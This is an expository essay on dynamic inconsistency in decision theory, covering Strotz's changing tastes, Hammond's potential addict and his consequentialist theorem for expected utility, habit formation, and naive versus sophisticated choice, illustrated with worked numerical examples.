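# Dynamic inconsistency in agents whose preferences shift with accumulated context

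## How acceptable steps can add up to an unacceptable result

Dynamic inconsistency is a conflict between the plan an agent judges best at one time and the choices it judges best later, even though it has learned nothing new in between. It can arise when an agent's evaluations depend on its context, meaning everything it has chosen, received or undergone so far. Such an agent may approve each step it takes and still reach an outcome it would have rejected at the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes the general pattern as a series of choices that serves a person's concerns badly, although each choice on its own seems to serve them well. Its examples include self-destructive addiction and repeatedly putting off the next contribution to a retirement fund.

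The modern literature begins with the economist Robert Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956). Strotz imagined a person who has a fixed stock of goods to consume over a certain period and chooses the path of consumption with the highest utility as he evaluates it today. Strotz then asked whether this person, if free to reconsider, would keep to the path even if his later desires and means were just as he had expected. In general he would not. Strotz saw nothing "patently irrational" in a person in such an "intertemporal tussle", but thought a rational person would have to take it into account. Later theorists have disagreed over the remedy. Some hold that the preferences themselves are at fault, and others that the agent should plan around its later choices, or carry out its plan in spite of them.

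### Trees, plans and rankings

A decision tree is a diagram of choices and chance events in order, with an outcome at the end of each path. Paths divide at nodes. The agent chooses at some nodes, usually drawn as squares, and chance determines the path at others, usually drawn as circles. A plan specifies what to choose at every choice node the agent might reach. If the tree has no chance events, a plan picks out a single path. Otherwise, it must include an instruction for each way the chance events might turn out, such as driving over the pass if the road is open and taking the train if it is not.

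Textbook decision theory gives the agent one ranking of outcomes and keeps it fixed throughout the tree. An agent whose evaluations shift needs a separate ranking for each history, so let x ≿ₕ y mean that an agent with history h finds x at least as good as y. Dynamic consistency is then the requirement that the plan which the agent judges best at the start should remain best in its judgement, for what is left of it, at every node to which the plan leads. A slightly stronger condition on the rankings themselves secures this in every tree. Suppose that the agent, after history h, takes the step a, and let x and y be two ways in which things might go on from there. For all h, a, x and y:

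x ≿ₕₐ y if and only if (a, x) ≿ₕ (a, y).

The left side is the comparison the agent makes after the step, and the right side is the one it made beforehand, between two courses that both begin with the step. *Meta-preference, endogenous preference formation and dynamic choice* (Hayashi, 2024) adopts a condition of this form as an axiom.

Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, express the same idea in terms of utility, for a consumer who spreads her wealth over three periods. Let U₁(c₁, c₂, c₃) be her utility function in the first period and U₂(c₂, c₃ | c₁) her utility function in the second, which may depend on what she consumed in the first. Her tastes have not changed if, with c₁ fixed at any level, U₁ is a strictly increasing function of U₂, so that both functions rank all pairs (c₂, c₃) in the same order. Selden and Wei credit Blackorby and co-authors (1973)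 with showing that this condition is necessary and sufficient for the consumer to keep her plans at all prices and incomes. An agent that violates it may still carry out a particular plan if its decision tree never includes a pair of options that its earlier and later preferences rank differently. If the tree does include such a pair, the agent undergoes a preference reversal, meaning that it prefers x to y at one node and y to x at a later one.

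Many arguments about such agents also depend on separability, the principle that what is rational at a node depends only on what the agent can still reach from it.

### The potential addict

The economist Peter Hammond published the best-known example of a reversal in 1976. Lotito describes its decision tree in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*. A person is deciding whether to start taking an addictive drug. At the first node, n₀, he can refuse the drug, which leads to abstinence (outcome c), or take it, which leads to a second node, n₁. There he can stop while the drug is still harmless (outcome a) or carry on and become addicted, with serious consequences for his health (outcome b). Chance plays no part, and he is certain that he will become an addict if he starts.

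At n₀, the agent's first choice is to take the drug and stop in time (a), his second is to abstain (c), and his last is to become addicted (b). At n₁ he prefers b to a, because being addicted, in this example, just means having that preference. He can no longer choose c by then, and the example doesn't specify whether he wishes he had never started.

The formal condition fails at n₁. Before he starts, he ranks "take it, then stop" above "take it, then carry on", but once he has started, he ranks carrying on above stopping. If he always pursues whatever he currently ranks highest, he sets out for a, changes his mind at n₁ and ends with b. He originally ranked b last of the three outcomes, and he could have had c for certain. Hammond observed that a person who foresaw the reversal might well have chosen differently at the first node.

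The tastes of Strotz's consumer change with the date, whatever he does, while the tastes of Hammond's addict change because of his own first choice. Hammond states in the abstract of his 1976 paper, reproduced in the University of Warwick's *Rational Individual Choice and Consequentialism*, that a choice function on a decision tree (a rule that gives the agent's choice at each node) can handle both kinds of change. For the analysis, it is enough that a later ranking overturns an earlier one.

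### The stepping example

A numerical case lets the same failure repeat itself. There are five positions, numbered 0 to 4, and the agent begins at 0. At each position it may stop for good or move one place forward, and at position 4 it has to stop. From position h, the agent values ending at position n at

5d − 3d², where d = n − h.

Here d is the distance from the agent's current position to where it ends up. Staying put is worth 0. Ending one step ahead is worth 5 − 3 = 2, two steps 10 − 12 = −2, three steps 15 − 27 = −12, and four steps 20 − 48 = −28. The first term rewards progress, and the second penalises distance more and more heavily. If the agent could take fractions of a step, it would always prefer to end five-sixths of a step ahead of its current position. The positions could represent levels of spending, with h as the level the agent is used to. The agent would then welcome spending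 a little more than h, but spending a lot more would look reckless to it.

| Agent stands at | Ending at 0 | Ending at 1 | Ending at 2 | Ending at 3 | Ending at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | −12 | −28 |
| 1 | −8 | 0 | 2 | −2 | −12 |
| 2 | −22 | −8 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | −42 | −22 | −8 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | −68 | −42 | −22 | −8 | 0 |

The agent cannot move back, so the values to the left of each zero only show how it judges positions where it could have stayed. Each row is an ordinary ranking. From position 0, for instance, the agent ranks 1 first, then 0, 2, 3 and 4. The problem comes from the differences between rows.

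A myopic chooser treats each choice as if it were the last. At position 0, it compares stopping there (worth 0) with ending at position 1 (worth 2), and it moves. At position 1, the two options have the same values as before because the distances have not changed, so it moves again. After four moves, it is at position 4.

A naive chooser looks further ahead. It compares all the plans open to it and follows the one that now looks best, without asking whether it will later stick to it. At position 0, the best plan is to go to 1 and stop there, so the agent considers positions 2, 3 and 4 and rejects them. Once it reaches 1, however, stopping is worth 0 and going on to 2 is worth 2, so it adopts a new plan to go to 2 and stop there. It changes its plan in the same way at 2 and 3, and so it also ends at position 4. By its original ranking, this outcome is worth −28, the lowest value in the row,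 while stopping at 1 would have been worth 2 and staying at 0 would have been worth 0.

The final step, from 3 to 4, shows how this happens. Judged from position 0, it lowers the value of the result from −12 to −28, a loss of 16. The loss is 10 judged from position 1 and 4 from position 2. But the agent decides whether to take the step at position 3, where it counts as a gain of 2. Writers on dynamic choice often call the agent at each node a separate "self", and in those terms the selves who would object to the last step never get to decide on it.

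No later self objects either, because each prefers its own position to every earlier one. At position 4, the agent assigns 0 to its own position, −8 to position 3, and −68 to having stayed at the start. The figures −28 and −68 therefore reflect opposite preferences between staying at 0 and ending at 4, one held at the start of the walk and the other at the end. These figures are meaningful only within a row, since a unit of value at position 0 need not equal a unit at position 4. The reversals would survive any rescaling of a row that kept its order.

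Lotito, like much of the literature, uses "myopic" and "naive" for a single procedure. The two give the same result in the stepping example, but they could differ if the first step were unpleasant. If ending one step ahead were worth −1 and ending two steps ahead were worth 3, a naive chooser would take the first step and a myopic chooser would not. Both choosers respect separability, because at each node they consider only what lies ahead and give no weight to plans made at earlier nodes. Neither predicts its own later choices the way a sophisticated chooser does by backward induction (solving the last nodes first and working back to the start).

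### New information and cyclic preferences

New information can change an agent's plan without making the agent dynamically inconsistent. A driver who sets out for a mountain pass and turns round on hearing that snow has closed the road has not reversed a preference. Her plan, if it was complete, already included turning round in that event. For this reason Lotito defines dynamic consistency for cases without new information or involuntary error, and Strotz assumed that his consumer's expectations come true. The stepping agent can know its own formula from the beginning, so it learns nothing at position 1 that it could not have worked out at position 0. The distinction is harder to draw with real people because an observer sees the changed plan but not the reason for it, so experimenters need data on what people expected beforehand.

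An agent with stable preferences can also reach a bad outcome step by step, if those preferences form a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Warren Quinn's case of the "self-torturer", who has an electrical device attached to his body. Its settings go from 0 to 1000, each with slightly more current than the last. Once a week he may move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently go back. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers the next one. Yet he prefers setting 0 to setting 1000, at which he would be in excruciating pain.

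The self-torturer moves up the dial much as the stepping agent walks from 0 to 4, but he need not change his preferences along the way. While still at setting 0, he can prefer setting 1000 to setting 999 as strongly as he will when he reaches 999. He has a single ranking that contains a loop, while the stepping agent has five loop-free rankings that contradict one another.

### Habits under a single utility function

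Habit formation is the most closely related problem, because tastes actually change with past consumption. A small calculation shows that a person can still follow her original plan when this happens. She drinks either coffee or tea in each of two periods. In the first period, coffee gives her 5 units of utility and tea gives 3. In the second, her enjoyment depends on what she has become used to. After coffee, a second coffee gives only 1, and tea gives −1 because she misses her coffee. After tea, coffee gives 2, and tea gives 4 because she has acquired a taste for it.

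| First drink | Second drink | First-period utility | Second-period utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | Coffee | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Coffee | Tea | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| Tea | Coffee | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Tea | Tea | 3 | 4 | 7 |

In the second period, she wants whichever drink she had in the first. But her initial ranking of the sequences already reflected this, since she preferred coffee twice (6) to coffee followed by tea (4), and tea twice (7) to tea followed by coffee (5). Her best plan is to drink tea both times, and she still wants tea when the second period comes.

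The result does not depend on the particular numbers. The total has the form u(x₁) + v(x₂ | x₁), where x₁ and x₂ are the two drinks. Once the first period is over, u(x₁) is a constant, and adding a constant to v does not change the ranking of the second drinks. Selden and Wei's condition therefore holds for any v, however strongly the habit affects it.

Myopic choice still does badly in this example. A myopic drinker takes coffee first, since 5 exceeds 3, and then coffee again. Because she doesn't look ahead, she gets a total of 6 when she could have had 7. A naive drinker plans to have tea twice and never has a reason to change that plan, so naive choice does not harm her, although it ruined the stepping agent.

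History affects the two agents' evaluations differently. The drinker uses a single function in which past consumption is one input, so each complete sequence has the same total whenever she considers it. The stepping agent measures everything from a point set by its history, so the complete walk from 0 to 4 has a different value at every node.

The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy built a whole theory of addiction on the drinker's pattern. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, take rationality to mean "a consistent plan to maximize utility over time". In their model, utility at any moment depends on an ordinary good y, an addictive good c and a stock S of past consumption of c, which grows as the person consumes and decays at a rate δ. The person chooses a lifetime path that maximises

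∫ e^(−σt) u[y(t), c(t), S(t)] dt

within a budget, where σ is a constant rate of time preference. If the good is harmful, a larger stock lowers later utility and may lower earnings too, and the person counts these losses as part of the price of consuming now.

Becker and Murphy call a person potentially addicted to c if consuming more of it now leads him to consume more later. For quadratic utility and earnings functions, this happens when (σ + 2δ)α_cs exceeds −α_ss. The coefficient α_cs measures how much a larger stock raises the marginal utility of consumption, and −α_ss measures how fast the marginal value of the stock itself falls as the stock grows. The condition is easier to satisfy for people who discount the future heavily. If the effect is strong enough, the person's steady level of consumption becomes unstable, so consumption slightly above that level keeps rising and consumption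 slightly below it falls to zero. A fully informed person can thus consume more and more of a harmful good over time. He chose the whole path at the outset and would choose the rest of it again at every date, whereas Hammond's addict had meant to stop. Rising consumption alone therefore doesn't distinguish his case from the walk to position 4.

Strotz had already explained in his 1956 paper why such plans hold. In a section on generalisations, he let utility at each moment depend in any way on past and even later consumption, provided the function does not include the date at which the person makes the evaluation. Plans are then consistent if and only if the person discounts the future at a constant rate. Becker and Murphy's model meets both requirements.

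However, assuming a single overall function is a substantial assumption. Becker and Murphy drew on earlier work on habits, including Pollak's *Habit Formation and Dynamic Demand Functions* (1970). In a sequel, *Habit formation and long-run utility functions*, Pollak asked whether some utility function always accounts for the demand that a consumer with habits eventually settles on. He found a counterexample, and showed that for a linear form of habit formation, such a function exists only under a specific condition.

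Even a deliberate change of taste can be dynamically consistent. Hayashi considers a person who wants to acquire a taste for complex music. If she dislikes it now, the choices she will make after acquiring the taste look wrong to her now, and if she already likes it, there is nothing to acquire. Hayashi resolves this by letting her rank packages of present consumption, the life that follows, and the preferences she will have while living it. She may judge that life with the new taste will be happier, and be willing to pay for it. The consistency axiom then ensures that when she later follows the new taste, she chooses exactly what she had planned.

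### Where reversals come from

A preference can reverse as time passes, even if the agent does nothing. Strotz pointed out that a person may weigh a future pleasure by its calendar date or by its distance from the present. Someone who looks forward to champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday need not give it more weight in August than in June. If the weight depends on how far off the day is, it changes as the day approaches, and the person keeps his plans only if he discounts at a constant rate. Strotz called constant discounting the harmony case, in which the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is the same in 1956 as in 1957.

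Suppose instead that a reward of size A, t days away, is worth A/(1 + t), and compare 60 in ten days with 100 in twelve. Today the smaller reward is worth 60/11, about 5.5, and the larger one 100/13, about 7.7. The two values are equal on the eighth day, and by the tenth the smaller reward is worth 60 and the larger only about 33. If each reward lost 10 per cent of its value for each day of delay, the larger would stay ahead throughout, by 81 to 60 on the tenth day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites psychological experiments which suggest that discount curves cross in people and other animals. Strotz relied on everyday observations, such as the resolution to start saving next month, the "last" cigarette, and the used car with nothing to pay for two months.

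Craving is a state that changes how an agent ranks its options. In *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin write utility as u(c, s), where c is consumption and s is a state such as hunger or addiction. They cite an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in which office workers' current hunger affected which snack they chose for delivery a week later. When the snack would arrive at a hungry time of day, 78 per cent of the workers who were hungry when they chose picked an unhealthy one, against 56 per cent of those who had just eaten. When it would arrive after lunch, the figures were 42 and 26 per cent.

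Loewenstein and colleagues attribute this to a mistake in prediction. People foresee the direction in which their tastes will change but underestimate the amount. A person now in state s′ predicts her utility in state s to be (1 − α)u(c, s) + αu(c, s′), where α, between 0 and 1, is the size of the error. A student under stress may start smoking, planning to quit at graduation, then continue because she has become addicted. Her plan can fail even if her true lifetime utility is consistent, as in Becker and Murphy's model, because she forecast it wrongly. Hammond's addict, by contrast, knows what the drug will do to him, but his two rankings still conflict.

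Some real users try to restrain themselves, which suggests that they are in his position. Bernheim and Rangel, in *Addiction, Cognition, and the Visceral Brain*, note that users check into rehabilitation centres and take disulfiram, a drug that makes any later drink unpleasant. Rehabilitation is weak evidence, since it may also weaken the habit, and Becker and Murphy's model allows for spending on that. Disulfiram is harder to explain with their model, because a person who expects to make only choices she now approves of has no reason to penalize them.

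A shifting reference point comes closest to the stepping example, in which the agent measures every outcome from its present position. Ownership is the standard case. Loewenstein and colleagues report an experiment by Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein (2000) in which people given a coffee mug wanted $6.37 on average to sell it, while people without one would pay only $1.85. The usual explanation is that owners adapt to having the mug, so losing it hurts more than getting it pleased them. The two prices came from different people, so the experiment does not show that any one person's preference changed.

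Loewenstein and Adler (1995) showed subjects a mug and asked them to imagine owning it and to state the price at which they would sell it. After a delay, the same subjects received the mug and wanted significantly more for it. They had underestimated how much owning it would affect them, so the result reflects a wrong forecast as well as a change of taste, as with the student who smokes. But a subject who had planned to accept an offer between the two prices would now have refused it.

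## Hammond: the fault lies in the preferences

A preference reversal, whatever its cause, leaves the agent with two conflicting rankings of the same outcomes. Hammond argued that no method of choosing can correct for this conflict. In 1976 he showed that neither naive nor sophisticated choice makes the potential addict's decisions coherent. In 1988 he published a theorem that implies a rational agent acts on one fixed ranking throughout every decision tree. If Hammond is right, better planning cannot solve the addict's problem, because the addict's preferences are defective.

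### Coherence and the potential addict

Hammond called the addict's situation an "essential inconsistency". At first the addict ranks taking the drug and stopping in time above abstaining, and puts addiction last, but after a first dose he ranks addiction above stopping. The reversal matters because abstaining lies between the other two in his first ranking. If he had ranked abstaining last, he would have taken the drug whether or not he foresaw his change of mind, and if he had ranked it first, he would have refused either way.

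Hammond also distinguished consistent choice from coherent choice. Lotito reports that, by Hammond's definitions, naive and sophisticated choice are both consistent, but neither is coherent unless the essential inconsistency is absent. Consistency in this sense is a weak condition. In papers from 1982, Hammond used a version that any path through a tree satisfies, since each step continues some plan that the earlier steps left open. Coherence is a much stronger condition, because a single ordering of the outcomes has to explain the choices. One can test whether the addict's choices are coherent by removing outcomes from his tree and seeing where he ends up.

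| Outcomes in the tree | Naive choice ends at | Sophisticated choice ends at |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | b | b |
| a and c | a | a |
| b and c | c | c |
| a, b and c | b | c |

No single ordering fits the first three rows. The addict ends with b rather than a, a rather than c, and c rather than b, which forms a cycle. The two methods agree on every pair, so switching methods cannot remove the cycle.

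If he had ranked abstinence last from the beginning, naive and sophisticated choice would both lead to b whenever b was available and to a otherwise, just as if he had always had the ordering b, a, c. If he had ranked abstinence first, both methods would fit the ordering c, b, a. In this tree, the two methods are coherent exactly when they coincide. Similarly, for consumers with changing tastes, Selden and Wei give conditions under which the two methods select the same consumption plan, and under which a consumer with one unchanging utility function would have selected it too.

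The naive stepping agent fails the same test. If it could end only at position 0 or position 4, it would stay at 0, because it values position 0 at 0 and position 4 at −28. If it can also stop at 1, 2 or 3, it ends at 4.

Later writers disagree about whether the sophisticated addict is dynamically inconsistent. Lotito holds that he is not, because he carries out the plan he adopts. In *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, Etchart-Vincent (2002) counts both the naive and the sophisticated addict as inconsistent, since the naive one abandons the plan he judged best and the sophisticated one never begins it.

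### The premises of the 1988 theorem

In Philippe Mongin's *Interview of Peter J. Hammond* (2019), Hammond recalled how he arrived at the theorem. His supervisor, James Mirrlees, had introduced him to the money pump, a standard argument for transitive preferences in which an agent pays for one exchange after another. Hammond thought the argument neglected how losing money would affect the agent's willingness to pay, so he looked for a better one. In 1977 he published one for decision trees without chance nodes. Three years later, he realised that adding chance nodes would make the same reasoning yield the independence axiom of expected utility theory. The full theorem appeared in his *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (1988).

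The theorem concerns a behaviour norm, a rule that specifies the acceptable moves at every choice node of every decision tree. Several moves may be acceptable at a node, but at least one must be, because the agent has to do something. Hammond (1992) restates the three premises in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*.

The first premise is consequentialism. Let F(T) be the set of outcomes that the agent could bring about in tree T by following one plan or another, and let A(T) be the outcomes it could reach by making only acceptable moves. For any two trees T and T′:

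if F(T) = F(T′), then A(T) = A(T′).

The shape of a decision tree therefore makes no difference, and the norm reduces to a rule for choosing from sets of feasible outcomes. Hammond traces the idea to John von Neumann, who held that a theorist can replace a game of many moves with a single choice of strategy.

The second premise, consistency, concerns the part of a tree that begins at a given node. If β(T, n) is the set of acceptable moves at node n, and T(n) is the part of T from n onwards, then

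β(T, n) = β(T(n), n).

The agent should accept the same moves at n whether it reached n through the larger tree or faces the rest of the tree as a new problem.

The third premise is an unrestricted domain: the norm covers every finite tree that can be built from the given outcomes. Hammond thinks a theory of choice is plainly insufficient if it works only for some trees. Under this premise, Selden and Wei's conditions are not enough for a consumer whose tastes change, because they secure good behaviour in only one class of problems.

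The addict violates consequentialism. If a single binding decision at n₀ let him choose among a, b and c, he would take a. The original tree has the same feasible outcomes, but he ends with b if naive and with c if sophisticated.

### From the premises to expected utility

The first part of the proof uses only small trees. Suppose x is an acceptable outcome when the feasible set is F, and let y be any other member of F. Consider a tree whose first node offers every member of F except x and y, and a move to a second node, n₁. At n₁ the agent chooses between x and y. The feasible set of the whole tree is F, so x is acceptable in it by consequentialism. The agent can reach x only through n₁, so x must be an acceptable choice there. By consistency, x is also acceptable when the choice at n₁ stands alone as a tree with the feasible set {x, y}, which is written x R y.

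Suppose y is also acceptable in the straight choice. Then the agent may choose y at n₁, and it may already move to n₁ to reach x. So y is also acceptable in F.

These two results imply that R is an ordering. It is complete because at least one member of every pair is acceptable under the norm. To show that it is transitive, suppose that x R y and y R z. At least one member of the set {x, y, z} is acceptable. By the second result, if z is acceptable then so is y, and if y is acceptable then so is x. So x is always acceptable in this set, and x R z follows from the first result. An agent that meets the premises therefore cannot make circular choices like the addict's.

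With chance nodes, the outcomes become lotteries, and the theorist finds their probabilities by multiplying along each path. Let p, q and r be lotteries. With probability α, chance takes the agent to a node where it chooses between p and q, and otherwise the agent gets r. Judged from the start, it faces a choice between two mixtures, αp + (1 − α)r and αq + (1 − α)r. At the later node it simply chooses between p and q. Consequentialism and consistency together require the two choices to match:

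αp + (1 − α)r R αq + (1 − α)r if and only if p R q.

This is the independence axiom, which requires α to be above zero. If α were zero, both mixtures would be r, and the condition would make the agent indifferent between any p and q. Hammond therefore excludes branches with zero probability.

Many people violate the axiom in a pair of problems devised by the economist Maurice Allais, which Lotito sets out as trees. In the first, they prefer $1 million for certain to a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. In the second, they prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Each problem can begin with an 11 per cent chance of reaching a node where the agent picks either $1 million or a gamble that pays $5 million with probability 10/11. The problems differ only in the other 89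 per cent of cases, which pay $1 million in the first and nothing in the second. A person with these preferences plans to take the sure million in the first problem and to gamble in the second, although the options at the node are the same.

Hammond accepts that perhaps a large majority of people choose this way, but he thinks they may be making a mistake. In *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond, 2022), he quotes an example from the statistician Leonard Savage. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio for $93.85 because the increase in price seems small. Then he reflects that if he already had the car, he would not spend that much on a radio.

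The three premises alone do not yield expected utility. Hammond shows this with preferences like those of a person who always prefers the lottery with the lower risk of death, and considers the chance of winning a prize only when the risks are equal. Such preferences satisfy all three premises, but no utility function can represent them. Whatever utility the function assigned to death, a large enough gain in the chance of the prize would outweigh some small increase in the risk.

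Hammond closes the gap with a continuity premise. Keep the shape of a tree fixed and let its probabilities approach some positive limit. If a move is acceptable at every late stage of the approach, it must be acceptable at the limit. The cautious person violates this. Offer him lottery K, with a 1/2 chance of death and otherwise nothing, and lottery L, with a 1/2 + 1/m chance of death and otherwise the prize. However large m becomes, he accepts only K. At the limit the risks of death are equal, and he accepts only L. With such preferences excluded, a theorem by Herstein and Milnor (1953) gives the expected utility formula

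U(p) = Σ p(y)v(y),

where p(y) is the probability of outcome y, and v is a utility function whose zero point and unit are arbitrary.

### The objection from separability

Philosophers including Edward McClennen, Isaac Levi, Teddy Seidenfeld and Katie Steele have questioned these premises. The main objection is that the proof relies on separability from the start. It repeatedly cuts off part of a tree and treats the agent as if it had just arrived there, which doesn't fit an agent whose preferences depend on its context. For the addict, choosing between a and b after a first dose is a different problem from choosing between them beforehand, but the premises treat the two as the same problem and so count him as inconsistent when his choices differ.

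Etchart-Vincent divides the assumptions further, distinguishing separability, which she calls consequentialism, from the reduction of compound lotteries. Reduction means that an agent treats a lottery in stages as equivalent to a single lottery with the multiplied probabilities. Given an ordering, continuity and both principles, an agent is dynamically consistent if and only if it satisfies independence. Hammond uses this connection to defend independence, but a person who rejects independence can still be dynamically consistent by giving up separability or reduction. Giving up reduction would change nothing for the addict, because his tree contains no chance events, so the dispute in his case is about the past.

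Separability has strong intuitive support in cases involving chance. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, imagine two tickets whose payoffs depend on a number drawn from 1 to 500. Once you learn that the number was either 5 or 18, only the payoffs for those two numbers matter to the comparison. They distinguish this principle from Savage's stronger principle that the outcomes two options share should not affect how you rank them before you learn anything. Many theories reject Savage's principle but can still accept the weaker one. However, the example concerns possibilities that the evidence has ruled out, whereas the addict's first dose actually happened and is the reason he now ranks b above a.

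Hammond replies that consistency is "almost tautological". An agent that has reached node n faces only what lies ahead, and an earlier recommendation does not bind it if it would now do something else. In 2022 he went further, writing that plans are typically inconsistent but that this is irrelevant, because actual behaviour at a node is by definition what the agent does there.

That defence succeeds for consistency, but the separability assumption then depends on consequentialism. We can define the addict's behaviour at n₁ as whatever he does there, which is b. He would still choose a over b in a binding decision at n₀, and consequentialism forbids the difference because the feasible outcomes are the same. Mongin records Hammond's view that consequentialism does "by far the most work" and should hold in every continuation of a tree as well as in whole trees. An opponent of separability would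 deny that it should hold in every continuation.

The 2022 paper replaces the premises with a single condition on preferences between pairs of outcomes. There must be a rule of behaviour that lets the agent avoid predictably regrettable outcomes in every finite tree. This condition again leads to an ordering and independence. But whether an outcome counts as regrettable at a node depends only on which alternatives are still feasible there and which uncertain events are still possible. Someone who thinks a broken promise or a past dose should count can raise the same objection.

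Hammond also raises two worries about McClennen and the economist Mark Machina, who, as he reads them, treat the rest of a tree differently from a new one. He first asks why history should matter in risky trees but not in trees without risk. If it mattered in both, Hammond's argument for an ordering would fail too, yet both men assume that the agent has one. This is a fair challenge to anyone who assumes an ordering but rejects his argument for it, though it has less force against Levi and Seidenfeld, whom Hammond lists among the few critics who reject the ordering axiom. His other worry is that something precedes every tree, so the theorist would have to investigate past resolutions before giving any advice. That would make the theory harder to apply, but an addict could answer that his past still makes a difference.

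Anthony DiGiovanni raised a separate objection, about the completeness of the ordering, in a comment on Vasco Grilo's *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (2026), an online summary of the 1988 paper. He said the result shows only that we can represent behaviour as if the agent had complete preferences, not that the agent should compare all its options that way when deliberating. An agent that cannot compare two options might accept either, just as an indifferent agent would.

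The premises still restrict what such an agent can do. Suppose someone cannot compare a job as a doctor with a career in music, even when the doctor's job pays slightly more. She can take the better-paid doctor's job now or move to a second node, where she chooses between music and the doctor's job at its ordinary salary. She may move on because music is acceptable to her, and then take the doctor's job because it is acceptable too. She would then have the same job she turned down, at lower pay. To avoid this while still accepting either option in a fresh choice between them, she would have to let what she had declined affect her choice at the second node, and consistency rules that out.

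### Writing history into the outcomes

Hammond can accommodate an agent who cares about the past. If having made a resolution matters to the agent, the theorist can add the resolution, and whether the agent kept it, to the description of the outcome. For the addict, "stopping after a first dose despite a craving" could be a different outcome from "taking a dose that one has arranged in advance to be the last". The two problems would then offer different outcomes, so his choices need not conflict.

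The economist Amartya Sen had accepted broad descriptions of outcomes that include actions and violated rights, but believed that they would still fail to capture some moral assessments. Hammond answered that one can always widen the descriptions to capture those too. He conceded that this makes consequentialism a tautology until someone specifies which features count. He would rather people argue about which features to include than about consequentialism itself.

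The move weakens the theorem in two ways. First, if the descriptions are fine enough, every choice concerns a new outcome, and almost any behaviour maximises some ordering. The naive walk to position 4 becomes faultless if "position 2, reached from 1" is a different outcome from "position 2, as seen from 0". The premises then constrain the agent only if the theorist has an independent reason not to draw such distinctions.

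The second problem concerns the unrestricted domain. The proof moves outcomes x and y from one tree to another. If x is "stopping after a first dose", some of the required trees end in x although the agent never takes a dose. If x is "keeping a resolution", some trees contain no resolution to keep. Hammond wants a complete theory to cover even problems that are "entirely hypothetical", but in these trees the description of the outcome contradicts the tree that leads to it. The theorist could leave such trees out, but the proof may then lack the comparisons it needs. Otherwise the norm must apply to cases that could not occur, and it is hard to see why a rational agent should be bound by what it requires there.

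Hammond does not always want the past included. He criticises the view that a population should have the highest possible average welfare, because it leads to reversals unless the calculation includes everyone who has ever lived. For example, one person lives at a welfare level of 10 and dies. The next generation contains one person at level 2, and a planner can add another at level 4. With all three people counted, the addition lowers the average from 6 to about 5.3, so the planner decides against it in advance. Once the first person has died and is no longer counted, the addition raises the average from 2 to 3, and the planner reverses the decision.

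Counting the welfare of the dead would remove the reversal. In Mongin's interview, Hammond rejects this option. He calls it an obvious assumption that the welfare of long-forgotten ancestors is irrelevant to present decisions, so he maximises total welfare instead. On the total view, adding the extra person is an improvement both before and after the first death. Whether to count the dead is an ethical judgement here, and it decides between two theories of population.

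### When the shift is unavoidable

Even someone who accepts every premise can conclude only that the rankings must agree, not which ranking the agent should use. Hammond notes that any ordering that satisfies independence will produce behaviour that meets the three premises. The stepping agent could use its ranking from position 0 at every node and stop at 1. It could also use its ranking from position 4 throughout, in which case it would walk to 4 and approve of the whole journey from the beginning.

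An agent may also be unable to make its preferences coherent, because its tastes will shift whatever it decides, as those of Strotz's consumer do. Hammond's later theory sets aside the "transformative" experiences that some philosophers discuss, along with decision trees that change in ways the agent could not predict. The addict's problem is neither of these, because his change of taste is in the tree from the start and he is certain of it. The naive addict and the sophisticated one both fail the standard of coherence, even though the first ends up addicted and the second abstains. The second does better by the ranking they share at n₀, where the addict still has to decide whether to take the drug.

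## Sophisticated choice and precommitment: planning around later preferences

Hammond's addict cannot control what he will want after a first dose, but he can foresee it when deciding whether to take one. Strotz thought that a rational person in this position should treat her later preferences as facts about her situation and rule out plans she will abandon, just as a consumer rules out plans she cannot afford. He saw her later disobedience as a limit on her choices, like her budget.

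Strotz described two strategies for an agent who expects her preferences to change. In consistent planning, which later writers call sophisticated choice, she looks for the best plan among those she will actually carry out. In precommitment, she prevents her later self from departing from the plan she prefers now, or attaches a penalty to doing so. Tyson (2007), in *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner*, traces the terms "naive" and "sophisticated" to Pollak's *Consistent Planning* (1968), which also found a mistake in Strotz's account of the sophisticated consumer.

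### Solving the tree from the end

In backward induction, the agent starts with the last choice nodes in a tree. At each one, it predicts its choice from the ranking it will have there and replaces the node with the resulting outcome. It then works back to the first node in the same way. The addict, for instance, replaces n₁ with addiction. At n₀ he ranks addiction below abstinence, so he refuses the drug.

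Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, define the procedure for an agent with a separate utility function Uₜ in each period t, which may depend on everything consumed so far. If T is the last period, let Pₜ₊₁ for t = T be the set of all plans. Then, working backwards,

Pₜ = the plans in Pₜ₊₁ that maximise Uₜ at every node in period t.

The plans that survive to P₁ are the consistent ones, and the agent adopts whichever of them it ranks highest at the outset.

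In the stepping example, the calculation begins at position 4, where the agent has to stop.

| Position | Value of stopping | Where moving on leads | Value of moving on | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 2 | moves on |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 | stops |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | moves on |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | stays |

At position 2, the agent would like to go to 3 and stop there, but it knows that it would carry on to 4, so it stays at 2. At position 1, it can safely move to 2 because it will stop there. From position 0, however, ending at 2 is worth −2, so the sophisticated agent never sets out. It gets 0, which is better than the −28 of the naive walk but less than the 2 it would get by stopping at 1.

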